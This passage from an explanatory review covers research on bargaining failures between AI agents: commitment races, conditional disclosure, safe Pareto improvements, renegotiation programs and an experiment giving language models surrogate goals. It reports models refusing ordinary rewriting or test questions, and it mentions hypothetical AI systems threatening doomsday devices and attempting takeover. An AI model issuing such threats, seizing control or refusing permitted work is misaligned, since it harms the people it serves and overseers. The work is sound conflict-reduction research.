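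If Alice is closed-minded, she dares and crashes. If she is open-minded, she works out the prior probability p that she should have given to crazy predictors. Under that prior, the policy of always daring has an expected value of −10p and the policy of swerving when the predictor dares has an expected value of −1, so she swerves if p is more than 1/10. For example, she would swerve if she thought she should have considered both kinds of predictor equally likely.

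This differs from ordinary updating because Alice does not use the predictor's move as evidence. The move is strong evidence that the predictor is crazy, since an ordinary one would have swerved. If she concludes that p should have been 5 per cent, then always daring was worth −0.5, so she dares even though she is now certain to crash. Open-mindedness repairs an incomplete prior but otherwise leaves the updateless method unchanged. It lets an agent keep thinking after committing, instead of remaining tied to the first few hypotheses it considered.

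*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) is also about how much an agent should remain bound by its first view. It begins with a counterfactual mugging that Omega repeats using the result of a single coin toss. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that fixed its policy before the toss and then saw tails would pay 100 dollars at every visit, with no further toss that could win the money back.

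Being open-minded can leave Alice worse off. An ordinary predictor can foresee that daring will make her consider crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 from the same predictor. Macé and colleagues show that in general no policy can be both optimal by the revised prior and immune to this kind of exploitation. Alice could make herself immune by ignoring any new possibility that others might use against her. But if she thinks both kinds of predictor should have been equally likely, her expected payoff is −5 if she always dares and −1 if she swerves. Macé and colleagues therefore prefer the policy that can sometimes be exploited.

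In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo objected that the proposal recreates the commitment race, since agents could commit to outlandish strategies so that others become aware of them, revise their priors and give in. One of the post's authors replied that Alice would have swerved under the same prior if she had known about crazy predictors all along, so she is no worse off than an agent with full awareness. The reply added that others gain only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know. This is a fair defence of open-mindedness as a standard for Alice's own choice, but an agent with full awareness can also lose a commitment race. Soto reached much the same conclusion as Kokotajlo. He thought that the trade-off between learning and holding firm remains, and that open-mindedness helps explore which partial commitments look safe, though he noted that others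 still disputed this.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Commitments are dangerous mainly when they ignore what the other side has committed to. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitments to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1956 that a bargainer should commit to a conditional choice. In 1971 Nigel Howard analysed games in which one player at a time could make its action depend on the other's. Both players can do this at once if they use programs that read each other.

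In Chicken, both drivers could submit a version of CliqueBot that swerves if the other driver's program is identical and dares otherwise. Each then gets 2, while a driver who submits anything else gets at most 1, and neither needs to move first. But if one driver has already committed to daring unconditionally, a driver who then submits this program will crash.

Each of the AI systems that want 60 per cent could similarly promise to drop its demand if it found that the other had made an incompatible one. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that if one system knows the other's demand is revocable, it can make a high demand of its own and wait for the other to give way. Each may therefore prefer to make its demand unconditional.

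Another proposal would require a delay before any commitment takes effect. During that time, both systems would see the two demands and have a chance to discover the conflict. Each could then confirm or withdraw its own demand, depending on what the other decided, but this could start a new race over who confirms first. Kokotajlo noted a more general limit, which is that a conditional commitment is still a commitment, and an agent has to decide which exceptions to include. Thinking of the right ones takes time, during which the agent may learn of a threat and make an exception for it.

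### Sharing secrets on condition

Agents can also fail to agree because each knows something the other does not. Suppose two players dispute a territory worth 10, and a fight would reduce each player's payoff by 1. Player 1 would win with probability 0.8 if she is strong and 0.2 if she is weak. Only she knows which she is, and player 2 considers both equally likely. A strong player 1 expects 8 − 1 = 7 from fighting, and a weak one expects 2 − 1 = 1.

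Player 2 can make one offer to Player 1, who is equally likely to be weak or strong. If he offers her 7, she accepts either way and he keeps 3. If he offers 1, she accepts if she is weak, and he keeps 9. If she is strong, she fights, and he expects 1. Offering 1 gives him 5 on average, so he does that, and they fight half the time. Each fight destroys 2 units they could have shared.

A strong player 1 could prevent the fight by proving her strength, perhaps by showing player 2 her military plans. But suppose seeing the plans would help him prepare and reduce her chance of winning to one half. She could then expect only 4 from a fight, so he would not need to offer her more than that. She does better to keep the plans secret and fight.

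*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies devices that let agents disclose private information only if others have made suitable commitments. In the example, player 1 could commit to revealing her plans if player 2 has committed to giving 8 to an opponent who proves she is strong and 1 to any other. A strong player 1 then gets 8 instead of 7, player 2 gets 2 instead of 1 against her, and they never fight.

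DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for games with such devices. The theorem gives sufficient conditions for equilibria that are achieved without a mediator and are ex post efficient, meaning the outcome is Pareto optimal given what all the players privately know. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that implement conditional disclosure and form approximate equilibria, in which no player expects to gain more than a small amount ε by submitting a different program, given its beliefs about what the others know.

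The arrangement in the example requires two kinds of verification. Player 2 must be able to check that the plans are genuine, because a weak player 1 would otherwise claim to be strong and collect 8 instead of 1. Before player 1 reveals anything, she must be able to check that player 2 is bound to pay, because once he has seen the plans, he would rather offer 4. Reading source code may be enough to verify that player 2 will pay, if his program really controls what he does, but it isn't enough to verify the plans when the secret concerns something outside the program, such as the size of an army.

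Even with perfect verification, the players would have to agree on a payment for disclosure. If the player disclosing her plans is strong, any payment to her from 7 to 9 leaves both players at least as well off as fighting. But if she commits to disclosing only for 9 and the other player commits to paying no more than 7, she discloses nothing and they fight.

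## Reducing the cost of failed bargaining

The methods described so far are meant to prevent fights like the one over the military plans by getting the players to accept the same division, or at least compatible ones. Another approach leaves the players' demands unchanged and reduces the harm that results when those demands are incompatible.

### Instructing representatives

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) illustrates this approach with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each country can send an army or only its leader, and can either demand the desert or refrain. If both demand it, they fight a devastating war if both sent armies, but not if both sent only their leaders. But a country with an army can invade one without, so each does better to send an army whatever the other does.

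The two parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions, led by Alice and Bob. The parliaments trust the commissions' judgement but cannot predict what the commissions will do, because the game has several equilibria and there is no accepted theory for choosing among them. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parliaments cannot even assign probabilities to the outcomes. But each parliament can give its commission public, binding instructions, and can make them depend on the other parliament's instructions.

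Suppose both parliaments tell their commissions to send only the leaders, and to treat a clash between the leaders' demands as if it were as bad as war. They could enforce this by paying the commissions accordingly. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, since a country that kept its army could otherwise invade. With some illustrative payoffs, the outcomes correspond as follows:

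| Alice's and Bob's choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions pursue without armies | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | (−5, −5) | (−5, −5) | (1, 1) |
| Only Alice demands | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Only Bob demands | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Neither demands | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should choose the same way. If they would have started a war, their leaders now make incompatible demands and each country gets 1 instead of −5. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got anyway, so the parliaments don't need to know which case will occur.

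A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change of this kind. Let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the game that the players instruct their representatives to play instead. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome when the representatives play Γ, and let u give the original players' utilities. Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ))

for every player with certainty. It is a strict SPI if some player also has a chance of doing better.

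The certainty depends on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another option no matter what the other players do, and removing such options does not change how they play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if relabelling the options and changing the scale of each player's utilities turns one into the other. Some pairs of games match in several ways, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes only that play corresponds under one of them.

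The countries could instead agree directly on an outcome such as (1, 1), but Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why such deals often fail. Two drivers in a game of Chicken could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but if each expects to dare while the other swerves, neither sees any benefit in the toss. A driver who privately expects to swerve also has reason to claim otherwise to get better terms. Drivers with conflicting expectations can still agree to an SPI, because each prefers the new game under their own expectations.

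### Surrogate goals

Some SPIs require only one player to change its representative's instructions. One example is the surrogate goal, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017 to deflect threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice, a competitor, threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she wastes her money and Bob's business suffers.

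Before any threat arrives, Bob gives the agent the additional goal of preventing Alice from burning her own money. He makes the agent care as much about 100 burned dollars as about 100 dollars of hostile advertising, and he lets Alice verify this. Alice can now threaten to burn 100 dollars instead. The agent is as likely to give in as before, but if it refuses, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob 500 dollars and earn Alice 500, the advertisements would cost him 1,000, and the agent gives in 60 per cent of the time. Alice gains 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 100 = 260 dollars on average with either threat, since carrying out either one costs her 100. Bob loses 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 700 dollars on average if she threatens to run the advertisements, but only 300 if she threatens to burn money.

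So far Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of advertising, but this would hurt him if Alice overlooked the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the harmless threat a little cheaper for her. If a threat to burn 95 dollars works as well as a threat to spend 100 on advertising, Alice gains 262 dollars on average by switching. The difference could also compensate her for any doubt about whether the agent really cares about money being burned.

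Bob could instead have his agent refuse all threats, but Alice would then gain nothing from threatening and might respond with a commitment of her own. He could also pay her to leave him alone, but he would have to estimate how much her threats are worth. A surrogate goal avoids both problems because it does not change the bargaining position. That is also its main limitation, since Bob still leaves the market 60 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks, as Diffractor does, that threats should earn nothing would not consider the underlying problem solved.

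### Simulated conflict

Agents can also replace a real fight with a simulated one. They bargain as they otherwise would, but commit in advance to accept the result of a simulated war if they fail to agree. Single combat between champions is a historical precedent.

In the earlier dispute over a territory worth 10, each side loses 1 by fighting. If player 1 would win 60 per cent of the time, a war gives her an average of 6 − 1 = 5 and player 2 an average of 4 − 1 = 3. A lottery that awards her the territory with probability 0.6 gives them averages of 6 and 4. Each side keeps the chance of winning that its strength would have given it in a war, without the losses from fighting.

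Both players must know the probability of winning, so a player whose strength is secret may first have to reveal it. They must also agree on the lottery. Player 2 might insist on even odds, which would give each player 5 and leave neither worse off than a war would. If player 1 accepts only the first lottery and player 2 accepts only the even-odds lottery, they still fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, another bargaining problem that arises whenever several safe improvements are available.

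### Tokens, payments and outside bettors

Under the two assumptions about how representatives play, deciding whether changing their instructions can produce an SPI is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. Researchers have therefore looked at other kinds of commitment. In a token game, the players write down symbolic moves and commit to real actions that depend on what they wrote. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also allow payments.

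In one of their examples, two drivers play Chicken, and driver 2 has a third option, to concede, which gives driver 1 a payoff of 8 and driver 2 nothing. Driver 2 always does better by swerving, so he would never concede by default. But because conceding produces the highest total, the drivers can use it with payments to improve three of the four outcomes:

| What the drivers write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
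|---|---|---|
| Both dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| Only driver 1 dares | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Only driver 2 dares | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

For instance, if only driver 1 writes "dare", driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays him 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they use a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. Each payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the new game has the same structure. The drivers cannot keep this benefit if they agree never to crash, because writing "dare" would then be less risky and they might do it more often.

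If conceding is not an option, payments alone cannot improve this game, because every outcome except the crash already has the highest possible total, 6. The drivers can still profit by selling an outsider the right to a payment if both write "dare". They commit to real actions that avoid the crash and always produce a total of 6, and to payments that leave each of them with −9 in that case, so the outsider receives the remaining 6 + 18 = 24 units. If each driver writes "dare" one-sixth of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, the outsider expects to receive 24/36 = 2/3 and might pay the drivers that much in advance, which they share. They must not learn the price until they have written their moves, because they could infer from it how the outsider expects them to play.

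Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared several kinds of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) on randomly generated two-player games, with 50,000 games for each size from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments produced larger improvements than earlier methods, and produced them much more often. But payments also made it harder to choose among the improvements, because they gave players more ways to divide the gain. Games with random payoffs are a poor guide to how often real disputes have such improvements.

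### Programs that renegotiate

The parliaments made a joint change without estimating what would happen if they didn't. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines whether players who do have such estimates would each choose an SPI individually. The players are in a program game, and each may be wrong about which program the other will submit.

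They start from any program that a player might have submitted, which they call the default program, and build a renegotiation program around it. The renegotiation program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default program.
2. If both renegotiate, it works out what would happen if the two default programs played each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, it looks up the improvement it is willing to accept. If the other program accepts the same improvement, both carry it out. Otherwise, both carry out the default outcome.

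The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands a 50 per cent share. B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but if the demands clash, each tries to take over without using the device, which is still a bad result but better for both.

A player should be willing to use a program that can renegotiate if it never makes her worse off. If the other program does not renegotiate, or accepts only a different improvement, she gets the default outcome. If both programs accept the same improvement, she does at least as well as that. This argument holds if no program she might face treats her worse because hers can renegotiate. Even then, renegotiating is only guaranteed to be no worse for her in expectation, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also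 assume that an indifferent player will choose to renegotiate.

Renegotiation programs still face the selection problem. Suppose two players have 100 units to divide and neither can use more than 60, so the Pareto optimal divisions run from (60, 40) to (40, 60). Both demand 60, so each gets 0 unless they renegotiate. If player 1's program accepts only (60, 40) as an improvement and player 2's accepts only (40, 60), renegotiation fails and both get 0.

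DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each program accept a set of outcomes. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome in it improves on. In the example, each player can accept every outcome that gives the other player exactly 40 and themselves between 40 and 60. The only outcome in both sets is (40, 40). The players waste 20 units, but each gets 40 instead of 0.

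Player 1 can accept these outcomes without weakening her demand. Player 2 gets 40 in all of them, the same as if he gave her the 60 she wants, so he gains nothing by holding out. Accepting (50, 50) as well would be riskier. If player 2 would otherwise have settled for (60, 40), he could remove that outcome from his set and get 50, leaving her with 10 less. Each program can also make its set depend on the other program, so player 1 can leave out (40, 40) when it might displace a better result.

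Under their assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player is willing to use such a program, and that these programs guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto optimal outcome. A player would get this payoff by conceding everything the other could efficiently take. In the example, it is 40. If the players could divide the 100 units in any way, it would be 0, which is no better than a conflict that leaves both with 0, but the guarantee would still help if a conflict left each with −50. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) gives the example of mutually assured destruction, which both sides would avoid if each preferred giving in to any demand over annihilation.

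Yudkowsky's lists of steadily worse outcomes lead to the same minimum, but he did not prove that each player would choose to use them. The guarantee cannot be stronger without further assumptions, because a player who is confident that the other player will give in may refuse any improvement that gives the other player more than the minimum.

### Higher demands when conflict is cheaper

An SPI makes everyone at least as well off for any given set of demands, but the players may choose different demands once they know conflict will be less harmful. Suppose each player in the last example can either insist on 60 or ask for half and give way if the other insists. If both ask for half, each gets 50. If only one insists, that player gets 60 and the other gets 40.

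Let z be the probability that the other player insists. Without renegotiation, insisting yields 60(1 − z) and asking for half yields 50(1 − z) + 40z = 50 − 10z, so insisting is better only if z is below 0.2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player insists one-fifth of the time and expects 48. If renegotiation raises the payoff when both insist to 40, insisting yields 60(1 − z) + 40z = 60 − 20z, which is better than asking for half for any z below 1. Both players then insist, and each gets 40. They are worse off than without renegotiation, even though it raised the payoff when both insist and left the other payoffs unchanged.

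Players may therefore take part in an SPI only if doing so does not encourage the other side to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes this condition precise in two ways. Participation independence means an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other agent did not take part. Foreknowledge independence means it makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other agent would not take part.

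An agent can satisfy the first condition and violate the second. It might demand 60 per cent whether or not the other agent takes part, but have chosen that demand only because it expected the other to take part. If it had known that the other would refuse, it would have demanded 50 per cent. A player who insists on 60 per cent because renegotiation has made clashes less damaging violates the second condition in this way.

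Participation independence means that the other agent cannot get better terms by refusing the SPI. It is enough for DiGiovanni and colleagues' results, given their other assumptions. The case for foreknowledge independence is less settled. One argument is that it protects agents that do not use SPIs. If an AI system raises its demands because it expects to renegotiate, and then meets a system that cannot, destructive conflict is more likely than if the first system had also been unable to renegotiate.

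Foreknowledge independence may also require agents to adopt surrogate goals early. An agent that already cares about the surrogate goal has something to lose when it decides how firmly to resist threats. If its owner makes that decision first, knowing that any threats will be harmless, he has little reason to be careful. Oesterheld has pointed out that the problem could begin long before the agent exists, since a plan to use surrogate goals in 20 years might change many decisions someone makes in the meantime.

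Oesterheld has also identified a gap in the justification for SPIs. The parliaments' new instructions are better than telling the commissions to play the original game, but they may not be better than every other instruction. Aliceland might prefer to order its commission to demand the desert no matter what. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by allowing any program as the default, so a player who prefers an aggressive program can add renegotiation to it.

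### Timing, punishment and verification

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the players commit independently. This excludes commitment races and some agents that reason alike. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton require each agent either to believe that its own commitment is negligible evidence about the others' commitments, or to ignore such evidence, as a CDT agent would. An EDT agent facing a near-copy might meet neither condition. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, unpublished work suggests that the main argument does not need simultaneous commitments, but nobody has checked this fully.

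The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation has turned out to be more doubtful. The argument for it is that punishment would be pointless. If player 1 offers a fallback only to players who don't bargain harder against her because of it, a player who bargains harder loses the fallback. But player 2 may not examine her program that closely. He might use a crude rule, such as demanding more from anyone who uses SPIs, perhaps because he fears that a more discerning policy would let others exploit him.

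Lukas Finnveden found a more specific flaw. In the published version of the program, player 1 offers the fallback to any player whose program can renegotiate, however aggressively. Player 2 could therefore stop accepting (60, 40) and hold out for (40, 60), knowing he will get 40 if this fails. *Update for readers*, a note added to the forum version of Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's post, accepts that the argument for the guarantee is "pretty questionable" as it stands. The proposed repair is to offer the fallback only if the other player has not become more aggressive in response to it. The note's author thinks this is promising but is not very confident that it works. The forum version now calls the required beliefs "arguably strong", whereas the original called them mild.

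Renegotiation also requires players to verify what a program would have done in situations that never arise. Player 2 must be able to confirm that player 1 would have demanded 60 even if he had refused to renegotiate. Otherwise, he can't rule out that she raised her demand because he was willing to renegotiate. He could in principle check this by reading her whole program, but that would be harder if the program were a large neural network. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that surrogate goals might require less verification. If player 1 gives her agent a surrogate goal and leaves all the bargaining to it, player 2 may only need to verify that the agent has the goal.

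Earlier rules may prevent agents from using an SPI even when they would want one. The Center gives the example of developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had already killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have made an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available, but others would then have to trust the system to apply it correctly.

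### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat harmless threats like harmful ones. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they then corrected by hand. Each scenario has three versions. In the first version of one scenario, a restaurant owner refuses to buy a listing in a company's fraudulent business directory, and the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him. In the second, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. In the third, it makes a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

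The paper compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, which taught a model to respond to threats to burn money the same way it responds to ordinary threats.

The third method had three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote the scenario, replacing that threat with the corresponding ordinary one. It then responded to the rewritten scenario without seeing the original. Separating the steps matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers first fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

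The models needed detailed instructions for the test to be meaningful. Some were inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made every method look successful. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers therefore added examples of threats that are and are not worth giving in to. They sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

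Fine-tuning produced the closest match, followed closely by the three-step method, and the simple prompt did much worse. This order was the same across the models tested, although the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. They used up to 69 scenarios for the main fine-tuning runs and kept 32 for testing. Training GPT-3.5 on its own earlier responses worked better than training it on responses from the more capable GPT-4. The three-step method was unreliable with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

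A surrogate goal should affect only how an agent responds to threats. An agent that started campaigning against artists who burn banknotes, for example, would be wasting its owner's resources. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. They estimated roughly how much each method changed the probability that the model would act:

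| Method | Approximate change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | 9 |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10 |

The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of these tests, mostly because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4 did not do much worse with the simple prompt, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality. The three-step method has an advantage in all these tests because it leaves the model's usual behaviour alone unless the first step detects a threat to burn money.

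No agent in the experiment played the threatener, so the results do not show whether a real opponent would trust the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might respond to hostile advertising with its own campaign. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might follow the simple prompt more reliably.

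Following such a policy is easier than working out when to adopt one. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that, in its researchers' experience, current models help with some tasks but are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. The Center has not published scores to support this informal impression. It plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out an SPI, misunderstand what counts as an SPI, or express too much confidence about questions that experts still dispute.
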